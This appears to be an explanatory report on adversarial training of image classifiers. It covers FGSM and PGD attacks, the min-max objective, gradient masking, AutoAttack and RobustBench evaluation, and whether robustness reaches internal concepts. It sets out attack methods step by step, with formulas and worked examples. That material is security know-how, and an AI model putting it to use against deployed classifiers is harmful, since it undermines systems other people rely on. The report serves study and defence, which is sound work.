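# Adversarial Training and Its Effect on Label Robustness, Representations and Concepts

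## Adversarial examples and three kinds of robustness

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks, most often image classifiers, resist inputs that someone has altered to fool them. During training, an attack algorithm searches for the small change to each image that most increases the current network's loss, and the network then learns from the altered image with its original label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made the method fast enough to use. This report follows the version in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017).

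Goodfellow and colleagues took the existence of adversarial examples to suggest that even very accurate classifiers are "not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels. Three years later, Mądry and colleagues wrote in their introduction that current models are "not learning the underlying concepts in a robust manner". Yet the objective they proposed, which minimises the loss under the worst allowed perturbation, contains only the input, the perturbation, the network's weights and the label, with no term for concepts. Adversarial training might therefore make a network's internal concepts robust, or it might make only the output label robust and leave whatever the network represents about wings, wheels or fur as easy to disturb as before. Finding out which happens requires examining the classifier's internals.

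### From pixels to a label, and back

An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and outputs one score per class. It can be divided into an encoder and a head. The encoder, which is nearly the whole network, turns an image x into a vector R(x), the activations of the last hidden layer. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) call this vector the representation in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, it has 2,048 entries. The head is a single linear layer that computes each class score as a weighted sum of the entries of R(x). The predicted label is the class with the highest score.

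Training needs a number for how wrong the network is. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class y:

L(θ, x, y) = −log p(y | x, θ)

Here θ is all the weights. A probability of 0.9 on the correct class gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Training computes the gradient of L with respect to θ, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. It then moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

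In the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) describe an attack as the reverse of training. The attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, has one entry for each pixel value, and ordinary backpropagation computes it.

Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this on a photograph of a panda and GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time. They computed ∇ₓL, kept only the sign of each entry, and moved every pixel value by ε = 0.007 in that direction:

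x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

A step of that size matches the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and the two pictures look the same to a person. The radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints them, reports that the network classified the original as "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The loss on the correct class rose from 0.55 to at least 4.9.

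Szegedy and colleagues had named such inputs adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of why so faint a change can have such a large effect starts with a weighted sum, w·x. Adding a perturbation η changes the sum by w·η. If every entry of η has size ε and the same sign as the matching weight, the sum grows by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute weight. The effect therefore grows with n even though each value changes by only ε, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. This argument is exact for a linear model but approximate for a deep one. In a control experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, a handwritten-digit network trained with random noise still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial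 examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness is meaningful only relative to a threat model, the set S of perturbations δ that an attacker may add to the input. For images, Mądry and colleagues wanted S to capture perceptual similarity, so that a person would give the original and perturbed images the same label. In practice, S is nearly always a ball in some norm, and its radius ε is the perturbation budget.

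The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single value, so the ℓ∞ ball allows each value to move by at most ε. Image files store each colour channel of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software rescales to between 0 and 1. An ε of 8/255 therefore allows a change of up to eight steps on the original scale, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker can change all the values at once, raising some and lowering others. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values per image.

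The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 limit applies to all the pixels jointly. With ε = 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker can change every value by about 2.3/255 or change a single value by half its range. The single-value change falls outside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. A change of 8/255 to every value is inside that ball, but its ℓ2 length is about 1.74, so it falls far outside the ℓ2 ball. Neither ball contains the other, so robustness inside one does not guarantee robustness inside the other.

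Both balls only roughly approximate what it means for two images to look the same. For example, rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes its pixel values greatly without changing what it shows. Mądry and colleagues suggested richer notions of perceptual similarity as a direction for later work.

The attacker's knowledge also matters. University of Idaho's *Introduction to Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has the model's architecture, parameters and gradients. An attacker without these can still mount a transfer attack, which *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes as training a surrogate model, attacking it, and giving the resulting images to the real target. This works because, as Szegedy and colleagues had found, networks with different layers or different training data tend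 to fail on the same adversarial examples. Transfer attacks are usually less effective than white-box attacks. In Goodfellow and colleagues' digit experiments, the standard network misclassified 89.4% of the examples computed from its own gradients and 40.9% of those computed from an adversarially trained network.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a given attack within a given perturbation budget. Both the attack and the budget must be reported because the score depends on them. For example, the best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 46% against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against transfer attacks. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst perturbations within the budget, since a better search might have succeeded on some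 of the images where the attack failed.

### Label, representation and concept

A network processes a photograph of a male cardinal, a red North American songbird. The photograph could come from CUB-200-2011, which *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) describes as a dataset of 11,788 bird photographs in 200 species, each annotated for 312 visual attributes. An observer can record the species the network predicts, the vector of 2,048 activations in its last hidden layer, and what those activations indicate about the colour of the wing. Each of the three can be stable or unstable under attack. Let S be the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255.

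Label robustness at the image x means that the predicted class ŷ never changes:

ŷ(x + δ) = ŷ(x) for every δ in S

Label robustness means that no allowed perturbation changes the network's label, for example from "cardinal" to another species. The label doesn't have to be correct, so a network that labels every bird a cardinal is perfectly robust in this sense. Robust accuracy also requires the label to be correct.

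Representation robustness concerns the activation vector, which always moves a little when the input does. The definition therefore needs a tolerance τ:

‖R(x + δ) − R(x)‖₂ ≤ τ for every δ in S

Activations have no natural unit, so a distance of 5 may be tiny in one network and huge in another. Comparing distances across networks therefore requires some kind of scaling. When Engstrom and colleagues plot how closely an attack can match the representation of a target image, they divide the distance by the length of the target's representation vector.

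For concept robustness, let c be a function that takes the activations and returns a verdict on a named property, here "red wing" or "no red wing", by comparing a score with a threshold. The condition is

c(R(x + δ)) = c(R(x)) for every δ in S

If the score itself matters, the condition is that it changes by no more than some tolerance. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) introduces an attack on this kind of stability. The attack looks for the perturbation within an ℓ∞ bound that changes the concept readings most while keeping the predicted class the same. For the cardinal, it would succeed if the network still labelled the image "cardinal" but its wing reading changed from red to not red. Robust accuracy would count that image as a success for the defence.

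Each condition must hold for every δ in S, so a single counterexample shows that a network fails it, but even many failed attacks don't prove that the network meets it. The conditions also constrain different things, and a network can meet one but fail another.

### A readable property may go unused

The function c is often a probe, which is a small classifier trained separately from the network. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes how researchers run a trained network on examples annotated for the property, collect the activations at some layer, and train the probe to predict the property from them. A concept bottleneck model instead has c built in. It first predicts a list of named concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then computes the label from that list.

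"Concept" here means a property that such a function can read from the activations. It does not imply that the network understands wings or sorts birds as a person would.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the property. Belinkov points out that the probe and the network are trained separately, and that the probe's score doesn't measure how the network does its own task. The activations may contain what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls "leftover" information from earlier processing, which later layers never use. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained language models on data where every example had the same value for some linguistic property, so the property was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the activations.

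In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features that a truth probe relies on also affect a model's answers. They used Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model, and instructed it to give false answers to factual questions. They split its activations into many candidate features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped 13% to 27% of True/False answers, depending on how many were removed. Deleting features with a large weight in the probe alone flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. Yet deleting the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as deleting the shared ones. A concept reading can therefore change a lot while behaviour hardly changes, which is a reason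 for caution about any attack that succeeds only against a probe. This evidence comes from deletions inside a language model, so it applies to perturbed bird photographs only by analogy.

Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a network doesn't use a property. A common test for use is to delete the single direction that the probe found and see whether the network's accuracy drops. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, ran this test on small sequence models and then trained a fresh probe on the altered activations. The fresh probe matched the original probe's accuracy in every case checked, because the activations carried the same information in other directions. Jiang then removed directions one after another until no linear probe did better than chance. This reduced the task accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing equally many random directions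 reduced it by less than 3%. The models depended on some of the properties that had looked unused after the single deletion for most of their accuracy.

A concept bottleneck model may not escape the problem. Its label is supposed to depend on the concepts, but its "red wing" score may not come from the wing. In the usual version of the bird dataset, a majority vote assigns each species one list of concepts, so every cardinal is labelled as having the same wing, even where a branch hides it. Saralajew and colleagues found that these lists agree with the annotations of individual photographs on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. A network can do well on these labels by recognising the species and supplying the matching list. When the researchers restricted a model to small image patches to trace where each score came from, its scores for wing, body and tail concepts relied on the head as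 a proxy. Such a "red wing" score could survive every perturbation in S because the bird's head is hard to disguise, and it would then meet the definition of concept robustness without depending on the wing.

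## The min-max objective and how it is trained

Ordinary training searches for weights that give a low average loss on the training images as they are. Mądry and colleagues wanted weights that still give a low average loss after an attacker has altered every image as harmfully as the threat model allows. For one image x with label y, the worst loss an attacker can cause is

φ(θ) = max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

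Adversarial training searches for the weights θ that minimise E[φ(θ)], the average of this worst loss over all images and labels. In practice, the average runs over a finite training set.

The objective is called "min-max" because it nests a maximisation inside a minimisation. The inner maximisation is the attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is the training. Keeping the label y fixed assumes that no perturbation in S changes what the picture shows.

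A low enough value of φ(θ) at an image guarantees a correct label there. With the cross-entropy loss, L below log 2 (about 0.69) means the correct class has a probability above one half, so no other class can score higher. If the worst loss over S is below log 2, the label stays correct under every allowed perturbation, including those from attacks not yet invented. Mądry and colleagues saw this as the advantage over defences designed against particular known attacks. However, the guarantee requires the true maximum, and for a deep network an attack algorithm finds only a lower bound on it.

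In 2017, Mądry and colleagues traced the idea of preparing for the worst case to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1945 studied decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. Goodfellow and colleagues had already described adversarial training as minimising the worst-case error under attack. Mądry and colleagues differed mainly in how hard they tried to solve the inner problem.

### The one-step attack

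Goodfellow and colleagues' formula for the panda, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It applies the weighted-sum argument to the loss itself, treated as linear near x:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ · ∇ₓL(θ, x, y)

The gradient takes the place of the weights, so the most harmful δ has size ε in every entry and the gradient's signs.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes y = +1 and y = −1, this answer is exact. The worst perturbation reduces the classifier's margin y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The inner maximum then has a closed form:

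φ(w, b) = log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. At ε = 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the error rose to 99%.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" trained deep networks on an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss at the FGSM example, recomputing the examples as the weights changed. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, this cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the trained network misclassified one, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

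For a deep network, the linear approximation gets worse as ε grows. One improvement is to take several small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, called this the basic iterative method and started it from the unperturbed image. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which works the same way but starts from a random point in the allowed set. PGD increases the loss by descending on its negative.

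### The training loop

For an ℓ∞ budget ε, a step size α and k attack steps, one update of the weights goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels. For each image x, draw a random perturbation δ with every entry between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x + δ, and add α times its sign to δ.
3. Project δ back into the allowed set. For the ℓ∞ ball, this means resetting any entry above ε to ε and any entry below −ε to −ε. Pixel values that have left the valid range also go back to its edge.
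4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken k steps.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed image x + δ, using the original label, and move the weights a little against it.
6. Continue with the next batch, attacking the updated network from new random starts.

Step 5 treats the perturbation as a fixed input, so the update doesn't account for how the new weights will change the perturbation that the attack finds. That change appears only when the loop runs the attack again. Mądry and colleagues trained only on perturbed images, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues, and later Kurakin and colleagues, mixed perturbed and unperturbed ones.

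A picture with two pixels is enough to follow the attack by hand. Suppose their values are 120 and 200 on the 0–255 scale, and let a and b be the changes to them in units of 1/255. The settings are those that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10: ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and seven steps. Suppose also that there are two classes and that the wrong class's score minus the right class's score is

z = −0.7 + 0.1a − 0.06b + 0.01ab

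The cross-entropy loss, log(1 + exp(z)), increases with z, so its gradient has the same signs as the gradient of z. The entry of z's gradient for the first pixel is 0.1 + 0.01b, which is positive everywhere in the allowed square. The entry for the second pixel is −0.06 + 0.01a, which is negative when a is below 6 and positive when a is above 6. In this example, the random start is a = 1, b = −5.

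| Step | Gradient signs (a, b) | After the step | After projection | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (1, −5) | −0.35 |
| 1 | +, − | (3, −7) | (3, −7) | −0.19 |
| 2 | +, − | (5, −9) | (5, −8) | −0.12 |
| 3 | +, − | (7, −10) | (7, −8) | −0.08 |
| 4 | +, + | (9, −6) | (8, −6) | −0.02 |
| 5 | +, + | (10, −4) | (8, −4) | +0.02 |
| 6 | +, + | (10, −2) | (8, −2) | +0.06 |
| 7 | +, + | (10, 0) | (8, 0) | +0.10 |

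Projection first takes effect at step 2, when the second pixel would otherwise have moved by 9. From step 4 onwards, it keeps the first pixel at +8, while the second pixel reverses direction because its gradient has changed sign. At step 5, z becomes positive and the label flips. The final pixel values are 128 and 200.

FGSM computes a single gradient at the unperturbed picture, where the signs are + and −, and jumps to (8, −8). There z is −0.06 and the label is still right, so an evaluation with FGSM alone would count this picture as safe. PGD doesn't find the true maximum either. It would need four more steps to reach it at (8, 8), where z is 0.26.

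### The cost of the inner loop

Each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Standard training needs one such pair per weight update. Seven-step PGD needs seven more to compute the perturbation, so training takes about eight times as much compute. The 40-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used for MNIST needs 41 pairs per update. They saved compute by not restarting the attack each time an image was used, since each image is used many times during training, with a new random start each time.

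FGSM training needs only two pairs of forward and backward passes per update, which mattered for large datasets. Kurakin and colleagues used 50 machines to train with one-step attacks on ImageNet, which has over a million training photographs. They also tried iterative attacks during training, but these took a lot of computation and did not improve robustness.

### What goes wrong when training uses FGSM

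The training method that needs less computation can fail completely. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways and attacked each version with ε = 8/255. The table shows the share of images each version labeled correctly.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
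| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM examples classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones but misclassified every PGD image. Kurakin and colleagues had already seen higher accuracy on attacked images on ImageNet, where an FGSM-trained network scored 76.6% on clean images and 88.7% on FGSM images with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. They called the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, and the perturbation is so simple and predictable that a network can learn to recognise it and infer the label. In their experiments the effect disappeared when they built the attack from the class the network gave the lowest probability, which doesn't require the true label.

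This explanation is probably incomplete. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack didn't use the true label, and attributes it to one-step training in general. After such training, the gradient at the clean image is a poor predictor of the loss a short distance away. For some step sizes, moving along the gradient sign even lowers the loss.

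*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) gave a more general account. When FGSM is used to approximate the inner maximum, the training loss has two kinds of minimum. In one, the network resists every allowed perturbation. In the other, the loss surface curves sharply near each training image, so the gradient there points in an unhelpful direction and FGSM produces weak examples. This second case, called gradient masking, doesn't make the network robust, because harmful perturbations still exist even though the gradient no longer leads to them.

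Their measurements on an ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained with the least-likely-class attack fit this account. They compared the directions of one-step and multi-step perturbations by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.13 for a standard network and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. Attacking the trained network through its own gradient gave a 26.6% error rate, while perturbations computed on an undefended network gave 36.3%, even though an attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't. Perturbations computed on the trained network were also less effective against other, undefended networks, so the trained network had made the attack weaker, not just learned to recognise it. Label leaking can't explain these results, because this attack never used the true label.

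PGD training largely avoids this problem because the attack starts at a random point and recomputes its direction several times, so a single misleading gradient matters less. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) compared both methods on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Under FGSM training, the losses on FGSM and PGD examples were similar early on but very different by the end, while under PGD training they stayed close throughout. Mądry and colleagues note that FGSM can be a reasonable choice for small ε, where the loss is often close enough to linear for both attacks to find similar examples.

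### How well PGD solves the inner problem

A weak attack can ruin training, so it matters whether PGD is strong enough. The loss of a deep network is not concave in the input, so gradient ascent could stop at a poor local maximum while a much worse perturbation exists elsewhere in the allowed set. To test whether this happens, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five evaluation images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, and ran it from every point until the loss levelled off.

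The runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as random pairs of points in the ball and at angles of nearly 90 degrees to each other. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Even so, the final losses for each image were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. The same held for standard and adversarially trained networks, though the adversarially trained networks had far lower losses.

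From this they conjectured that PGD can stand in for all first-order attacks, meaning those that rely on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. They expected that no such attack would find much higher maxima than PGD does, so a network that resists PGD should resist the whole class. They acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist where gradient methods rarely reach, and more restarts of PGD can't rule that out.

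Two public contests let outside researchers test the conjecture by attacking the group's robust networks. In *mnist challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which used one of the group's digit networks, 100-step PGD with 50 restarts left 89.62% accuracy in November 2017, and the best attack submitted by the time the contest closed in 2022 left 88.00%. In *cifar10 challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), a similar contest for CIFAR-10, accuracy was 47.04% under 20-step PGD and 44.71% under the best attack by August 2018. Specialists' attacks therefore lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points more than plain PGD, which is good support for the conjecture on these networks.

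The MNIST leaderboard also shows that the maxima are not fully interchangeable. A single 100-step PGD run left 92.52% accuracy, and 50 restarts broke nearly 3% more of the test images, so the starting point mattered for those images. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 88.25%, slightly below the original PGD result. This doesn't contradict the conjecture, which covers only gradient-based attacks, but it means that robustness to PGD slightly overestimates robustness in general. Later evaluation standards therefore combine several kinds of attack.

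Another criticism is that PGD maximises cross-entropy loss, although the attacker's aim is a wrong label and a higher loss doesn't always bring one closer. With three classes, for example, one perturbation might give the correct class a probability of 0.40 and each wrong class 0.30, for a loss of 0.92 and a correct label. Another might give the correct class 0.45 and a single wrong class 0.55, for a loss of 0.80 and a wrong label. An attacker who maximises the loss would choose the first, which leaves the label correct. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, therefore proposed giving the two sides different objectives. Their attacker tries each wrong class in turn and maximises that class's score minus the correct class's score, while the weight update still minimises cross-entropy.

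### Whether the weight update goes downhill

The outer problem is to find weights that reduce φ(θ), but φ is itself a maximum, so changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Step 5 of the loop treats the perturbation that the attack found as fixed and uses the gradient there. Mądry and colleagues justified this shortcut with a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s.

The theorem makes three assumptions: the set S is closed and bounded, the loss is differentiable in θ for every δ, and that gradient varies continuously with θ and δ. If exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

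∇φ(θ) = ∇L(θ, x + δ*, y)

with both gradients taken with respect to θ. A small change in the weights does shift the worst perturbation a little, but δ* was already a maximiser, so the shift has no first-order effect on the loss. The optimiser can therefore treat δ* as a constant, and a small enough step against the gradient at δ* reduces the worst-case loss.

The ℓ∞ ball is closed and bounded, but real networks break other conditions. Most contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, and many contain max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values. Both create points where the loss has no gradient. Mądry and colleagues argue that these points form a set of measure zero, so training should practically never land on one.

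PGD also returns an approximate local maximiser, not the global one. They point out that a local maximum is the global maximum of some smaller region S′ inside S, so the theorem applies to S′. The update then reduces the loss against an attacker restricted to S′, whereas the objective allows the attacker to use all of S. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the weight update can be misleading when the inner solution is far from optimal, as happens when a network trained with FGSM learns to mask its gradient.

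The most serious problem arises when several perturbations tie for the maximum. The theorem then gives only the slope of φ in a chosen direction h, which is the largest value of h · ∇L(θ, x + δ*, y) over the tied perturbations δ*. Mądry and colleagues stated a corollary that the negative gradient at any one of these perturbations is a descent direction, but their proof shows only that φ rises along the positive gradient. A smooth function would then fall in the opposite direction, but a maximum over tied perturbations can have a kink and rise in both directions.

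Suppose a network has two weights and two perturbations tie for the worst loss, with weight gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A step along (−2, −1), against the first gradient, lowers the first loss at a rate of 5 but raises the second at a rate of 1. The worst-case loss is the larger of the two, so it rises however small the step. A step along (0, −1) would lower both losses.

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to the corollary. Cevher's lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, give a one-line version, in which the loss is θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ ties, and a gradient descent step using δ = 1 makes θ negative, which increases |θ|. Cevher also reports that the perturbations found from different starting points are typically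 far apart, which agrees with the many distant maxima found in the 100,000-restart experiment. The evidence that makes PGD look like a reliable attack therefore also makes a unique worst perturbation look unlikely. Maxima with similar losses aren't exact ties, but real training takes steps of finite size, so a step can also increase the worst-case loss when there is a near-tie.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. In Mądry and colleagues' runs, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily on both datasets. Latorre and colleagues built an alternative update from the correct reading of the theorem, and on CIFAR-10 it gained robustness faster in early training and was more stable. But ordinary PGD training did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations. Latorre and colleagues write that current theory can't explain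 why.

Convergence isn't guaranteed either. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2023) proves that alternating best responses between attacker and classifier may never converge, even for a linear classifier in a game with a unique and robust equilibrium. Actual training changes the weights only slightly between attacks, so the proof describes an idealised version of the method. The evidence that adversarial training works comes more from measured results than from Danskin's theorem.

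### The results of 2017

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional layers and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a 0–1 scale. After standard training, the network correctly labelled 99.2% of clean digits but only 6.4% of those perturbed by FGSM. After PGD training, it scored 98.8% on clean digits, 93.2% under the 40-step attack used in training, and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, 100-step PGD with 20 restarts. Accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε passed 0.3, the limit used in training.

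CIFAR-10 was much harder. The wide network trained on PGD examples at ε = 8/255 reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images, about eight points below the standard network, and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Mądry and colleagues called the result far from satisfactory, but its robust accuracy was a large advance on the standard network's 3.5%, and later methods have raised it considerably.

### Why robust networks need to be larger

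A robust classifier has to put the whole box of allowed perturbations around each training image on the right side of the decision boundary, while a standard classifier only has to put the image itself there. A straight line may separate two sets of points and still cut through the boxes around them, so the robust boundary can be much more complicated, and a network needs more capacity to represent it.

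To test this, Mądry and colleagues began with a tiny MNIST network, with two filters in its first convolutional layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. Small networks learned to classify digits with standard training, but with PGD training at ε = 0.3, the smallest ones gave every image the same label. This collapse follows from the objective. With ten equally common classes, a network that assigns each class a probability of one tenth, whatever the input, has a loss of log 10, about 2.3, and no perturbation can increase it. If a network is too small to get its worst-case loss below 2.3 by using the image, a constant output is the better solution. A network with constant output has perfect label robustness, and its activations need not carry any information about the digit.

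Larger networks did not show the collapse, and their worst-case training loss kept falling as their size increased. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%, recovering much of the accuracy lost to robust training. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

Kurakin and colleagues had found a similar trend on ImageNet when they varied the number of filters in a network from half to twice the usual number. Their larger adversarially trained networks kept a greater share of their clean accuracy under one-step attacks, and usually under iterative attacks too. They suggested that their attempts at iterative training might have failed because the networks were too small.

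### Inside the robust digit network

The MNIST network was small enough for Mądry and colleagues to inspect its weights. The robust network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter multiplies each pixel by a constant, subtracts another constant, and sets negative results to zero, rather than detecting strokes or edges. Any pixel that stays below a threshold under attack therefore has no effect on later layers. The biases of the output layer were also very uneven across the ten digits, perhaps because some digits are easier to attack and training made the network less likely to predict them.

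Thresholding suits MNIST because nearly every pixel is close to 0 (background) or 1 (ink). At ε = 0.3, an attacker can raise a background pixel to 0.3 and lower an ink pixel to 0.7, and rounding at 0.5 undoes both changes. Tramèr and colleagues report that this rounding alone gives similar robustness without adversarial training, and they suspect that it helps explain why success on MNIST was hard to repeat on ImageNet. But when Mądry and colleagues built the modifications they had observed into a network by hand, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image. The two findings are hard to reconcile without knowing what the hand-built version contained. Either way, a first layer that thresholds pixels can account for much of the 89.3% without the network having a better concept of what makes a 3 a 3. This shortcut isn't available for ordinary photographs, because their pixels take every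 value between dark and light.

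## How much label robustness adversarial training gives

Adversarial training makes labels more robust. In 2017 it raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 3.5% to 45.8%, and by 2025 a network had reached 75% under a stronger attack with the same perturbation budget. These figures are upper bounds, and how close they are to the true robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack.

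### Why a failed attack proves little

An attack may fail only because the network masks its gradients. FGSM training is one cause of masking. Another is a layer whose output changes in steps, since its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A third is random noise added to the activations, which makes the gradient different each time it is computed.

Large class scores alone can make PGD fail. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a wrong class's score equals that class's probability. If the correct class's score is 110 higher, that probability is about e⁻¹¹⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁸, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point. Dividing every score by 100 would make the attack work again without changing any label.

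Several published defences have turned out to give little or no robustness. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public leaderboard of defended networks. One entry keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero, so its gradients are a poor guide to how a small change in the input will affect the output. It scores 18.5% under the standard test and 7.4% after more restarts of an attack that uses no gradients. Four other entries, with clean accuracies between 89% and 94%, score between 0% and 1.4%, compared with 0% for an undefended network.

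### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The standard test is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein assembled in 2020 from four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other maximises a ratio of differences between class scores, which stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by a constant. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

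Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models. In all but one case, they found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points, according to *AUTO-ART*, a review of evaluation methods (Talluri, 2026).

In a small example from Croce and colleagues, one robust network labels 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly without an attack. Plain PGD leaves 29 correct. The cross-entropy part of AutoAttack leaves 27, and the score-ratio part makes the network mislabel one more.

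A weak attack can also rank defences in the wrong order. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared add-on modules for an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Without a module, the network scored 49.1% under 20-step PGD and 44.3% under AutoAttack. Adding a module called CAS raised the PGD score to 50.0% but lowered the AutoAttack score to 43.4%. The paper's own module gained 9.5 points under PGD and 3.0 under AutoAttack.

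AutoAttack doesn't evaluate some defences reliably, so RobustBench restricts which defences it accepts. A defence must have generally non-zero gradients, classify without randomness, and contain no optimisation loop. The maintainers also welcome attacks adapted to a particular defence, and they publish each defence's lowest accuracy under any attack.

This second check has changed results at the top of the table. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) proposed MeanSparse, which adds operators to an already trained network to suppress small variations of its activations around their mean. It raised the leading CIFAR-10 network's AutoAttack accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. An adapted attack, which approximates the operators when computing gradients, lowered this to 73.10%, eliminating the apparent gain. Another network had 71.07% accuracy without MeanSparse and 72.08% with it, but the adapted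 attack lowered the latter to 68.94%.

### TRADES

The best-known change to the loss is TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019. Mądry and colleagues' objective asks for the correct label on the perturbed image. TRADES asks for the correct label on the clean image, and separately for predictions that stay the same under attack:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( p(· | x, θ) ‖ p(· | x + δ, θ) )

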